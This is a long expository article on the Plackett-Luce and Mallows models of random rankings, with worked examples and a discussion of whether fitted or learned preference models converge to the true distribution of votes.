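# Plackett-Luce and Mallows models of random rankings, and whether learned preference models converge to them

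## What does it mean for a preference model to converge to a distribution over rankings?

The Plackett-Luce and Mallows models are probability distributions over rankings. A ranking is a complete strict order of a set of candidates, meaning that it includes every candidate and has no ties. The candidates may be politicians, foods, films or products. *Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (Vitelli, Sørensen and colleagues, 2014) describes both models as among the most commonly used for such data. Plackett-Luce gives each candidate a positive weight and builds a ranking from the top down, so that candidates with larger weights tend to come earlier. Mallows starts from one central ranking and makes every other ranking less probable the further it is from that one.

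Both models use a few parameters to describe a large number of probabilities. As votes accumulate, a model fitted to them may converge to the distribution the votes come from, or it may converge to a different one.

### Rankings, profiles and the size of the problem

Three candidates a, b and c have six possible rankings: abc, acb, bac, bca, cab and cba, where abc puts a first and c last. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of musical taste, with rock, pop and classical as the candidates. One listener's vote might be rock first, pop second and classical last. A collection of votes is a profile. If it does not matter who cast which vote, the share of votes for each of the six rankings describes the whole profile. The shares add up to one, so any five determine the sixth.

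There are m! = m × (m − 1) × … × 1 rankings of m candidates, because any of the m can come first, any of the remaining m − 1 second, and so on. That is 24 rankings for four candidates, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. *Uncovering and displaying the coherent groups of rank data by exploratory riffle shuffling* (Choulakian and Allard, 2021) analyses two well-known datasets. One holds 5,738 rankings of five candidates, and all 120 possible orders occur in it, on average about 48 times each. The other is a survey by Toshihiro Kamishima in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and no order occurs more than three times. Even if all 5,000 people had given different rankings, they would have covered less than 0.14% of the possible orders. A table of raw frequencies would therefore assign zero probability to nearly every order, yet the next few thousand respondents would almost certainly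 give some of those orders.

This is the practical reason to use a model with few parameters. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (Fisher, 1922) describes the aim of statistics as replacing a mass of data with "relatively few quantities which shall adequately represent the whole". For the ten kinds of sushi, Plackett-Luce needs ten weights, of which nine are free because only their ratios matter. Mallows needs a central ranking and a dispersion φ, which sets the spread around it. An unrestricted distribution has 3,628,799 free probabilities, so each model can match only a tiny fraction of the distributions that a population might have.

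### Two readings of the same numbers

Suppose a distribution gives the ranking abc a probability of 60% and cba 40%. These probabilities can be read as shares of a population, where 60% of people hold the first ranking and 40% hold the second. The two groups want opposite things, and neither is mistaken. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) uses this reading for a system that learned from 1.3 million people how a driverless car should act when a crash is unavoidable. The probability of a ranking is the fraction of voters who hold it, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen voter holds it.

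The other reading dates to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Here the candidates have one correct order, and votes are imperfect attempts to report it, as when people try to order three jars by the number of beans inside. If the correct order is abc, a vote for cba is an error. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) describe Condorcet's model of these errors in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* A voter compares every pair of candidates and gets each comparison right with the same probability, above one half. If the answers form a cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), the voter starts again. In *Modal Ranking*, the same three researchers concede that the idea of a correct order is doubtful for political elections, where opinions are subjective, but find it much better suited to crowdsourcing, where many workers estimate something that has an answer.

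A distribution can also describe a single person. Noothigattu and colleagues use one to express their system's confidence that a given voter holds a given ranking. For automated voting, where learned models' predictions stand in for the voters, *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each voter has their own true ranking and treats prediction errors as noise around it.

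The mathematics is the same however we interpret the votes, but the standard of success depends on the interpretation. If the votes are noisy reports of one correct order, a method succeeds if it finds that order, and a poor description of the errors may not matter much. If the votes are the preferences of a population, a method that finds the majority's order but misjudges the minority's size or preferences has described the population incorrectly.

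### Fitting a model, and measuring how wrong it is

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to choose a model's parameters, picks the values under which the observed votes are most probable. With two candidates, Plackett-Luce reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a beats b is a's weight divided by the sum of both weights. If seven out of ten voters prefer a, their particular sequence of votes has a probability of about 0.0010 when the chance of preferring a is 0.5, and about 0.0022 when the chance is 0.7, which is the highest probability any value gives. Maximum likelihood therefore chooses 0.7, or weights in the ratio 7 to 3.

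An estimate is statistically consistent if it approaches the true value as the amount of data grows. Fisher's slightly different requirement was that the statistic should equal the parameter when calculated from the whole population. If 70% of a large population prefer a, the share in a random sample approaches 70% as the sample grows, so the estimate in the last paragraph is consistent. An estimate that used only the first ten votes would be right on average but not consistent, because it would not get closer to 70% as more votes came in.

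This definition assumes there is a true value to converge to. A misspecified model has none, because no setting of its parameters gives the distribution that produced the data. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example. Votes can form the same kind of cycle. If a third of the voters hold abc, a third bca and a third cab, then two thirds prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Bradley-Terry would need a's weight to exceed b's, b's to exceed c's, and c's to exceed a's, which is impossible. Fang and colleagues attribute this limitation to the model having too few parameters. Ten candidates have 45 pairwise probabilities, but the model has only nine free parameters to fit them.

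When no parameter value is true, one can still ask how far the model's distribution is from the real one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a common measure. Write P(r) for the true probability of ranking r and Q(r) for the model's. The divergence from P to Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(r) log [P(r) / Q(r)],

with the sum running over all rankings that occur under P. It is the average, over votes drawn from the truth, of the logarithm of how many times more probable the vote is under P than under Q. The lecture notes in Stanford University's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) prove that it is never negative and that it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

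In the example with two candidates, suppose the true probability for a is 70% and the model gives 50%. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.087, so the divergence is not symmetric like an ordinary distance, and its direction has to be stated. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a ranking that does occur, as a raw frequency table for ten kinds of sushi does. The divergence is also directly linked to maximum likelihood, because the expected log-probability that a model gives a new vote equals a quantity that depends only on P, minus D(P‖Q).

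The models so far use the same parameters for everyone. A learned preference model is fitted to people's comparisons or rankings and predicts preferences, often from features of the person or the candidates. Thies and colleagues split the usual design into two steps. A learned function turns the features into parameters, such as one weight per candidate, and a fixed formula, such as Plackett-Luce, turns the parameters into a distribution over rankings.

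*Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (2026) trains neural networks on the rankings of 4,000 respondents to the sushi survey, then uses them to predict the rankings of the other 1,000 from facts such as gender, age group and region, together with attributes of the sushi such as price and oiliness. One of the networks ends in a Plackett-Luce formula and learns by maximum likelihood. It has more than 800,000 parameters, but for any one respondent it can only output a distribution described by ten weights. The reward models used to train chatbots have a related design. As Fang and colleagues explain, a reward model assigns a number to each possible answer to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the difference between two numbers into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other.

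### Three targets

"Recovering the truth" from votes can mean recovering any of three things. The least demanding is the order of the candidates. *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023) points out that Plackett-Luce and Mallows each centre on a single order, which can be compared with the correct order or with the order that majorities of voters support. The second is the model's parameters, which are the weights in Plackett-Luce and the central ranking and φ in Mallows. The third is the whole distribution, meaning the probability of each of the m! rankings.

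If the model is right, the parameters determine the distribution and the distribution determines the order, but the reverse does not hold. Data can make the order clear while giving little information about the distribution. Hardly any two respondents in the sushi data gave the same ranking, yet *Signal Processing on the Permutahedron* (2021) reports that majorities agree on a complete order of all ten kinds. Most respondents prefer fatty tuna to each of the other kinds, most prefer tuna to each kind except fatty tuna, and so on down the list.

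A fitted model can also get the order right but the distribution badly wrong. Suppose 60% of a town's voters hold the ranking abc and 40% hold the reverse, cba. The most common vote is abc, and it agrees with every pairwise majority, each of which is 60 to 40. The right-hand column shows the rounded distribution from a Mallows model fitted to these votes by maximum likelihood.

| Ranking | Share of voters | Fitted Mallows model |
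|---|---|---|
| abc | 60% | 26% |
| acb | 0% | 19% |
| bac | 0% | 19% |
| bca | 0% | 13% |
| cab | 0% | 13% |
| cba | 40% | 10% |

The fitted model has the right order at its centre, which is enough for someone who wants only the winner or the majority's order. But it is close to useless as a description of the voters. It gives the lowest probability to the ranking held by the second-largest group, and almost two thirds of its probability to rankings that nobody holds. Its divergence from the true distribution is about 1.07, compared with 1.12 for a model that assigns all six rankings equal probability. The fitted dispersion, about 0.72, does not estimate any real quantity, since a town with two opposed camps has no true φ. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would change none of these figures.

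Researchers do not always try to recover the same thing, so a theorem about one target does not automatically apply to another. Caragiannis and colleagues study when a voting rule becomes certain to return the correct order as the number of votes grows, a property they call accuracy in the limit. This property concerns only the order, not the distribution over rankings. *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models* (2014) treats the most probable top candidate, the most probable ranking and the distribution itself as separate goals for a learner.

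### Two meanings of "consistent", and the question

The word "consistent" has a second meaning in this literature. Noothigattu and colleagues call a family of ranking distributions consistent if dropping candidates from a longer list leaves the same distribution that the family gives for the shorter list. For three candidates, the probabilities of abc, acb and cab, the three rankings with a above b, must add up to the probability of ab when only a and b are on offer. This property, called marginal consistency, is a property of the model and doesn't involve data, whereas statistical consistency is a property of an estimation method. *Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference for Partial Orders with Ties from Rank Data* (2024) describes Plackett-Luce as "marginally consistent", which doesn't imply anything about whether a fitted Plackett-Luce model approaches the truth.

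Suppose a model is fitted by maximum likelihood to votes drawn independently from P, a distribution over the m! rankings of m candidates. The model converges to P if the divergence from P to the fitted distribution shrinks to zero as the number of votes grows and m stays the same. If it does not, we can still ask whether the fitted distribution settles anywhere and whether it has the candidates in the right order. The answers may depend on whether P is a Plackett-Luce distribution, a Mallows distribution or neither. For a learned model, P varies with the features, and the same questions arise for each kind of person.

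The claim that a preference model converges to Plackett-Luce can be empty, because a network that ends in the Plackett-Luce formula outputs a Plackett-Luce distribution whether it has been trained on one vote or a million. The claim is informative only if it is about the voters, whose rankings might really have this form, or about a model that could have output another kind of distribution but did not. The corresponding claim about Mallows is that a learned model's errors follow the Mallows pattern. That claim is about a different distribution, which describes how predicted rankings scatter around the ranking a person actually holds.

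## How does the Plackett-Luce model generate a full order?

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking from the top down by drawing candidates at random. Each candidate's chance of taking first place is its weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. The model then removes the winner and draws second place from the remaining candidates, again with probability proportional to weight. It repeats this until one candidate is left, which takes last place.

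The model works like a lottery. Suppose a, b and c have weights 4, 2 and 1, and a box holds that many tickets for each. The first ticket drawn is for a with probability 4/7. If a is drawn, its other tickets are removed, leaving two for b and one for c. The next ticket is then for b with probability 2/3, which leaves c last. The ranking abc therefore has probability 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38%.

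### The product formula

For m candidates, write w₁ for the weight of the candidate in first place, w₂ for the weight of the one in second place, and so on. The probability of the ranking is

P = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₘ) × … × wₘ₋₁/(wₘ₋₁ + wₘ).

Each factor is the probability of one draw, which is the weight of the candidate chosen divided by the total weight of the candidates in the pool before that draw. There are m − 1 factors because the last candidate is the only one left. Some papers, such as *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026), include a final factor for that candidate, which always equals 1.

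With weights 4, 2 and 1, the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | First draw | Second draw | Probability | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 4/7 | 2/3 | 8/21 | 38.1% |
| acb | 4/7 | 1/3 | 4/21 | 19.0% |
| bac | 2/7 | 4/5 | 8/35 | 22.9% |
| bca | 2/7 | 1/5 | 2/35 | 5.7% |
| cab | 1/7 | 2/3 | 2/21 | 9.5% |
| cba | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/21 | 4.8% |

The most probable ranking always sorts the candidates from heaviest to lightest. When the final factor is included, the product of the numerators is the same for every ranking, here 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, so only the denominators matter. Each denominator is the total weight still in the pool, and placing the heaviest candidates first makes each total as small as possible. For abc the denominators are 7, 3 and 1, which gives a probability of 8/21. For cba they are 7, 6 and 4, which gives 8/168, or 1/21.

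The most probable ranking can still be rare. If there are ten candidates and each has twice the weight of the next, the most probable of the 3,628,800 possible rankings lists them in decreasing order of weight, and its probability is only about 0.34%.

Only the ratios of the weights matter because a common factor cancels in every fraction, so weights of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same table as 4, 2 and 1. Scores are the logarithms of the weights, so adding the same number to every score also makes no difference. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, fix one version by requiring the scores to add up to zero, which turns the weights in the example into 2, 1 and 1/2. Multiplying the scores does change the model. Doubling them turns the ratio 4:2:1 into 16:4:1 and raises the probability of abc from 38% to 61%.

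*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to train language models. The candidates are several answers to one prompt, such as computer programs. An answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the model in training than under a fixed reference model. Here too, adding a constant to the scores of all the answers to a prompt leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged.

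### Luce's choice axiom

Drawing in proportion to fixed weights follows from a single assumption about choice, now known as Luce's choice axiom. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced it in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Under the axiom, the odds of choosing one candidate over another do not depend on which other candidates are available. If people choose coffee twice as often as tea when those are the only drinks, they also choose coffee twice as often as tea when milk is on the menu.

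Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates Luce's result that the axiom implies weights when no choice has a probability of zero or one. Each candidate's weight can be defined as the probability that people choose it from the full set. When only some of the candidates are offered, the axiom implies that the odds between any two of them are still the ratio of their weights, so the new probabilities are proportional to the weights. Since the probabilities must add up to one, each is the candidate's weight divided by the total weight on offer. Any other set of weights that works must give the same probabilities for the full set, so it can differ only by a common factor.

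The axiom can also be tested against data. Suppose a beats b two times out of three, and b beats c two times out of three, so the odds are 2 to 1 in both cases. Under the axiom these odds multiply, so a must beat c with odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. Classical tests of the axiom use choices from every possible subset or from every pair, which real datasets seldom contain. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, work out what the rule requires when only some subsets are available.

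So far the axiom is about picking one candidate, not ranking them all. Han and Xu characterise Plackett-Luce by adding a second condition, which is that people rank by making the same kind of choice again and again from whatever remains. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, shows that this condition nearly contains the axiom already. Write p(a) for the chance of choosing a from all three candidates, and p(a,b) for the chance of choosing a when only a and b are available. Assume that p(a,b) is also the chance that a ranking of all three puts a above b. The rankings that do so are abc, acb and cab. Under repeated choice, abc and acb together have probability p(a), and cab has probability p(c) × p(a,b). So

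p(a,b) = p(a) + p(c) × p(a,b),

which rearranges to p(a,b) = p(a) / [p(a) + p(b)]. This is Luce's axiom for three candidates. Someone who doubts the axiom must therefore also doubt that people rank by repeated choice, or that the candidate they would choose from a pair is the one they rank higher.

The other half of the model's name comes from the statistician R. L. Plackett. In *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), he defined a probability distribution over the r! orders of r objects, with up to r! − 1 parameters, and applied it to election data. In *Permutation Probabilities as Models for Horse Races*, Henery (2008) calls the version with one weight per object Plackett's "first-order model".

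### Sorting noisy scores

Adding random noise to each candidate's score and sorting the candidates by their totals, highest first, can produce the same distribution. The result is exactly Plackett-Luce if the noise is independent for each candidate and comes from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value no greater than x is exp(−e^(−x)). With weights 4, 2 and 1, the scores are about 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The gaps between neighbouring scores are about half the noise's standard deviation of about 1.28, so the noise often changes the order.

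We can also describe the model using waiting times, which makes the result easier to prove. Suppose each candidate arrives after a random, exponentially distributed time, with an average wait of one divided by the candidate's weight. If we measure time in hours, the average waits for a, b and c are 15, 30 and 60 minutes. The candidates are ranked in the order they arrive.

The two versions agree because an exponential waiting time with average 1/w has the same distribution as Y/w, where Y is exponential with average 1. The negative logarithm of Y/w is log w − log Y, where log w is the candidate's score and −log Y has a Gumbel distribution. Taking the negative logarithm reverses the order, so the earliest arrival has the highest total.

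The first step in showing that the arrivals follow the product formula is to find the chance that a arrives first. The probability density for a to arrive at time t is 4e^(−4t), and the chance that neither b nor c has arrived by then is e^(−2t) × e^(−t). Multiplying these gives 4e^(−7t), and integrating over all times gives 4/7, which is the first factor in the formula.

The rest follows because exponential waiting times are memoryless. However long we have already waited for a candidate, the remaining wait has the same distribution as the original wait. So when a arrives, the waits for b and c effectively start over, and b arrives before c with probability 2/3. The same argument applies to every later place, for any number of candidates and any weights.

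In 1927, before Luce stated his axiom, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that people compare things by comparing noisy impressions of them, and he gave the noise a normal distribution. Yellott recounts in the 1977 paper that Luce noticed the simplest version of Thurstone's model made almost the same predictions for pairs as the choice axiom. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later found that Gumbel noise matches the axiom exactly for any number of candidates. Yellott remarks that if Thurstone had picked this distribution, he would in effect have discovered the choice axiom. Thurstone was unlikely to think of it, because it became prominent in statistics only from 1928.

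Yellott showed that when people choose only between pairs, some noise distributions other than Gumbel also give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so even unlimited data on pairs could not establish that the noise is Gumbel. When people also choose from sets of three, Gumbel noise is the only kind that satisfies the axiom, provided the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every candidate.

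In a horse race, the waiting times are the horses' running times, which determine the order of finish. *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* discusses a 1981 betting system that showed a profit at two racetracks and assumed exponential running times. That assumption is odd for a race, because it implies that a horse that has already run for a minute is no closer to finishing, on average, than it was at the start. Other distributions have since fitted the results better.

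### Near-duplicate candidates

The standard objection to Luce's axiom is that it handles similar candidates badly. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using the example of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. In the best-known version, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, so the car and the bus have equal weights. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The blue bus must have the same weight as the red one, so the probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3. More believably, the commuter still drives half of the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time, since a new colour of bus is no reason to stop driving. But this changes the odds of the car against the red bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates the axiom.

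The problem also appears in full rankings. With three equal weights, each of the six rankings has probability 1/6, so the car comes between the two buses a third of the time. Hardly anyone would rank the options that way, because people who prefer driving would put the car first and people who prefer the bus would put it last.

Plackett-Luce goes wrong here because it adds independent noise to the two buses' scores. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning, such as heavy traffic or a shortage of parking, makes the blue bus attractive too, so the buses should share most of their noise. With independent noise, the second bus gets a separate chance to come first.

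*Generalized Plackett-Luce Likelihoods* considers a race with six runners, three of whom are clones of equal strength. Each clone adds its full weight to the denominator. Giving each clone a separate chance makes sense if each can have a good or bad day independently of the others.

Duplicates also cause no problem if every candidate has the same number of them. In an example from Yellott's 1977 paper, someone chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then from a larger set with k identical copies of each. If the three drinks have equal weights, the chance of choosing coffee is 1/3 in both cases. Yellott considers it reasonable for these chances to match, and proves that Gumbel noise is the only independent noise for which they always do. But if the second set instead has two cups of coffee and one each of tea and milk, the chance of choosing coffee rises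 to 2/4, even though the person doesn't like coffee any more than before.

The usual reply is that the model is mathematically convenient. Fang and colleagues give this reason for its frequent use, while acknowledging that critics find the assumption too restrictive. Under Plackett-Luce, the probability of a ranking of ten candidates is a product of nine fractions, whereas independent normal noise generally leads to an integral with no such simple formula. People who give this reply accept the objection and defend Plackett-Luce only as an approximation, which should work best when the candidates are clearly different from one another. An analyst who knows that two candidates are copies can merge them before fitting the model. Partial similarity is harder to deal with because the weights don't show it, and two candidates with equal weights may be nearly identical or have nothing in common.

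## How does the Mallows model generate a full order?

In a Mallows model, the probability of a ranking depends only on how far it is from the central ranking. This is usually measured by the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite orders. If the central ranking is abc, then acb is at distance 1 because only b and c have changed places, and cba is at distance 3 because all three pairs are reversed. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of adjacent candidates that turns one ranking into the other.

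Write d for a ranking's distance from the centre. Its probability is

P = φ^d / Z,

where Z is the normalising constant, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each extra reversed pair multiplies the probability by φ. With φ = 1/2 and the central ranking abc, the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Reversed pairs | φ^d | Probability | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
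| abc | 0 | 1 | 8/21 | 38.1% |
| acb | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 | 19.0% |
| bac | 1 | 1/2 | 4/21 | 19.0% |
| bca | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 | 9.5% |
| cab | 2 | 1/4 | 2/21 | 9.5% |
| cba | 3 | 1/8 | 1/21 | 4.8% |

Plackett-Luce with weights 4, 2 and 1 gives the same probabilities except for bac and bca.

The third column adds up to 21/8, which is Z. For ten candidates the same sum would have 3,628,800 terms, but with the Kendall tau distance there is a short formula:

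Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

For three candidates and φ = 1/2 this is 3/2 × 7/4 = 21/8, as before. For ten it is about 296, so even the central ranking has a probability of about 1/296, or 0.34%. The constant is the same whichever ranking is at the centre because, as Vitelli and colleagues point out, relabelling the candidates doesn't change the distances.

### Noisy comparisons with restarts

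The statistician Colin Mallows published the model in 1957. According to Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, he explained it with a judge who compares candidates in pairs and makes independent errors. If the comparisons form a cycle, the judge starts again. When every comparison has the same chance of error, this is the process Condorcet described in 1785.

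Suppose the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability p. To produce a particular ranking with d reversed pairs, the judge must get those d comparisons wrong and all the others right. Relative to making no errors, each error multiplies the probability by p/(1 − p), so φ = p/(1 − p). An error rate of one third gives φ = 1/2.

With that error rate and three candidates, the judge produces abc with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27. The other five rankings have a combined probability of 13/27, and the two possible cycles have 6/27. Discarding the cycles leaves a total of 21/27, so the probability of abc becomes 8/21, as in the table.

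Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, warns that the probability of preferring one item to another in a single comparison is not generally the probability that it comes before the other in the finished ranking. The judge prefers a to c in two thirds of comparisons, but a comes before c in 16/21 of the rankings, or 76%. The two differ because restarting discards cycles, and c beats a in the more common cycle (a over b, b over c, c over a), so more of the cases in which c is ahead are removed. Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, study a version that keeps the cyclic votes. The comparisons then stay independent, but the result is no longer a distribution over rankings.

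Condorcet wanted to know which order was most likely to be correct. Lu and Boutilier credit him with proving that, for three candidates, it is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the votes. John Kemeny proposed the same rule for any number of candidates in 1959, but justified it with axioms about how to combine rankings. Peyton Young later proved that the rule gives the maximum likelihood estimate under Condorcet's model of errors.

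Mallows simplified a more general model, usually named after Bernard Babington Smith, in which every pair has its own probability. As Marden explains, that model needs 45 probabilities for ten candidates. Giving every pair the same error rate leaves one probability and the central ranking. Mallows also tried Bradley-Terry probabilities for the comparisons, but because of the restarts, the resulting distribution is not Plackett-Luce.

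The restarts make this a very inefficient way to generate rankings. With ten candidates and φ = 1/2, only about one attempt in 280,000 produces no cycle.

### Insertion and selection

The repeated insertion method avoids the restarts by adding candidates to the ranking one at a time, in the order of the central ranking. Jean-Paul Doignon and colleagues introduced it in 2004 for a study of approval voting.

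If the central ranking is abc, we start with a alone. We then put b below a with probability 1/(1 + φ) or above a with probability φ/(1 + φ), which are 2/3 and 1/3 when φ = 1/2. Next, we put c last with probability 4/7, in the middle with probability 2/7 or first with probability 1/7, since each step up multiplies the probability by φ. The probability of abc is therefore 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, and the probability of cab is 2/3 × 1/7 = 2/21.

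In general, the i-th candidate goes into place j of the partial ranking with probability

φ^(i−j) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)).

This works because the central ranking puts every candidate already in the list above the new one, so each place the new candidate moves up reverses one more pair. The numerators of the probabilities multiply to φ^d. The denominators don't depend on the places we choose, and their product is the formula for Z, so repeated insertion also proves that formula.

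Lu and Boutilier show that the expected number of random draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates if φ is not too close to 1, and at worst with the square of the number of candidates. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026) uses the method to simulate applicants' preferences over schools and keeps only the top of each applicant's list.

We can also build the ranking from the top down, as in Plackett-Luce. At each stage, we list the remaining candidates in their central order and choose the j-th with probability proportional to φ^(j−1). With φ = 1/2, the first choice is a with probability 4/7, b with probability 2/7 and c with probability 1/7. Of the two left, we choose the one that is higher in the central order with probability 2/3. This gives bac a probability of 2/7 × 2/3 = 4/21.

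Choosing the j-th remaining candidate passes over j − 1 candidates that the central ranking places earlier, and each of these creates a reversed pair. In Marden's example, the central ranking is abcde and the outcome is bdeca. Choosing b passes over one candidate, d two, e two and c one. The total, six, is the Kendall tau distance between the two rankings.

### How often one candidate precedes another

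Suppose y is k places below x in the central ranking. We want the probability that x comes before y in a random ranking.

If x and y are neighbours in the central ranking, so that k = 1, we can pair each ranking that has x before y with the one that swaps the two and leaves everyone else in place. Every other candidate is either above both x and y in the central ranking or below both, so the swap adds exactly one reversed pair and multiplies the probability by φ. The odds of x coming before y are therefore 1 to φ, and the probability is 1/(1 + φ).

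For candidates further apart, repeated insertion gives the answer. We can ignore candidates below y in the central ranking, because inserting them once x and y are placed cannot change the order of those two. We can also ignore candidates above x, because the procedure also works from the bottom of the central ranking upwards. That leaves k + 1 candidates, with x first and y last in the central order. We write S_n for 1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1).

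Before we insert y, the other k candidates are in some order. The probability that x is in place j is φ^(j−1)/S_k, because moving x from there to the top would remove exactly j − 1 reversed pairs. To end up ahead of x, y must then climb past x and the k − j candidates below it, which happens with probability φ^(k−j+1) × S_j/S_(k+1). Multiplying these two probabilities and adding the results for j = 1 to k gives

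P(y before x) = φ^k × (S_1 + S_2 + … + S_k) / (S_k × S_(k+1)).

Subtracting this from one and simplifying, for φ below 1, gives the formula that Kahng and colleagues prove in the same way:

P(x before y) = (k + 1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

With φ = 1/2, the probability that two candidates appear in the same order as in the central ranking is 67% for neighbours, 76% for candidates two places apart, 84% for three and 99% for nine. The formula does not depend on the total number of candidates, so adding more at the bottom of the central ranking leaves these probabilities unchanged.

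### The same φ with more candidates

Even though each pair's probability stays the same, the rankings as a whole become more alike as candidates are added. Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, measure this with a formula from Persi Diaconis and Arun Ram for the expected number of reversed pairs:

E(d) = mφ/(1 − φ) − Σ iφ^i/(1 − φ^i),

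where the sum runs from i = 1 to m. With φ = 1/2 it gives these values:

| Candidates | Pairs | Expected reversed pairs | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 10 | 45 | 7.27 | 16% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 97.3 | 2% |

Repeated insertion explains why the share of reversed pairs falls as candidates are added. With φ = 1/2, each new candidate is placed ahead of fewer than one earlier candidate on average, however long the list already is. Each insertion therefore adds fewer than one reversed pair on average, while the total number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates.

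Boehmer and colleagues warn that many experiments overlook this and test an algorithm on different numbers of candidates with φ fixed, as if this kept the votes equally varied. In one experiment they criticise, an algorithm's advantage over a rival grew when the number of candidates rose from 10 to 20. But with φ = 1/2, for example, the expected share of reversed pairs falls from 16% to 9%, so the algorithm may do better because voters agree more. Picking φ at random between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that with 100 candidates, this would produce a large cluster of elections in which the votes are nearly identical.

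Their remedy is a normalised parameter, norm-φ, equal to twice the expected share of reversed pairs. It is 0 when every vote equals the central ranking and 1 when all rankings are equally likely. The user chooses norm-φ, and a numerical search finds the φ that produces it for the given number of candidates. To keep the expected share of reversed pairs at 16% as the number of candidates grows from 10 to 100, φ has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.91.

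*Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) had already used the normalised parameter under the name rel-φ. It generated elections with 5, 10, 20 and 50 candidates at the same rel-φ and plotted them on maps where similar elections lie close together. The elections appeared in similar places regardless of the number of candidates.

Boehmer and colleagues then looked at real rankings of widely varying length: media rankings of American college football teams, daily Spotify song charts and stages of the Tour de France. They measured disagreement approximately, from how often each candidate takes each place. As the number of candidates changed, this measure stayed about the same in all three datasets, as it would with a fixed norm-φ. For the Spotify charts, the estimated φ was around 0.6 with 50 to 60 songs and around 0.8 with 160. This is good evidence against using the same φ for longer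 lists, at least for data like these. It doesn't show that the rankings follow a Mallows distribution, because many other distributions could have the same overall level of disagreement.

A fixed φ can still be the better choice. Boehmer and colleagues suggest the example of published lists of the best smartphones, where extending the list probably adds phones worse than those already on it. The existing phones' chances against each other should then stay the same, as they do with a fixed φ, but normalising changes them. With φ = 1/2 and ten candidates, the top candidate in the central ranking comes first about half the time. With 100 candidates and φ raised to 0.91 to keep the share of reversed pairs constant, it comes first only about 9% of the time.

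The same problem affects comparisons between fitted values. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, a company finds φ = 0.5 for rankings of 5 conventional advertisements and φ = 0.9 for rankings of 25 provocative ones, and concludes that opinions about the provocative ones are more varied. The expected shares of reversed pairs are about 25% and 35%, so the company is right on this measure, but the gap is smaller than one would expect from the two values of φ.

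Some versions of the model partly correct for the number of candidates. Vitelli and colleagues divide the distance by that number, m, so for Kendall tau φ = e^(−α/m), where α is the parameter. If α is set so that φ = 1/2 for ten candidates and then held fixed, the expected share of reversed pairs rises from 16% at ten candidates to about 21% at 100, instead of falling to 2% as it does when φ stays at 1/2.

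### Other distances and more dispersion parameters

The formula φ^d/Z also works with other distances, and the choice can change which rankings are more probable. This table shows how far bca and cba are from abc under six distances that Marden lists:

| Distance | What it measures | bca | cba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall tau | Pairs in opposite orders | 2 | 3 |
| Spearman's footrule | Total places moved | 4 | 4 |
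| Spearman's rho | Sum of squared places moved | 6 | 8 |
| Cayley | Swaps of any two candidates | 2 | 1 |
| Hamming | Candidates out of place | 3 | 2 |
| Ulam | Candidates to take out and reinsert | 1 | 2 |

Under the Cayley distance, the complete reversal cba is closer to abc than bca is, because a single swap of a and c produces it. That would be strange for preferences, since a reversed ranking disagrees with the central ranking about every pair. Spearman's rho, which Mallows also considered in 1957, penalises large moves more heavily than small ones.

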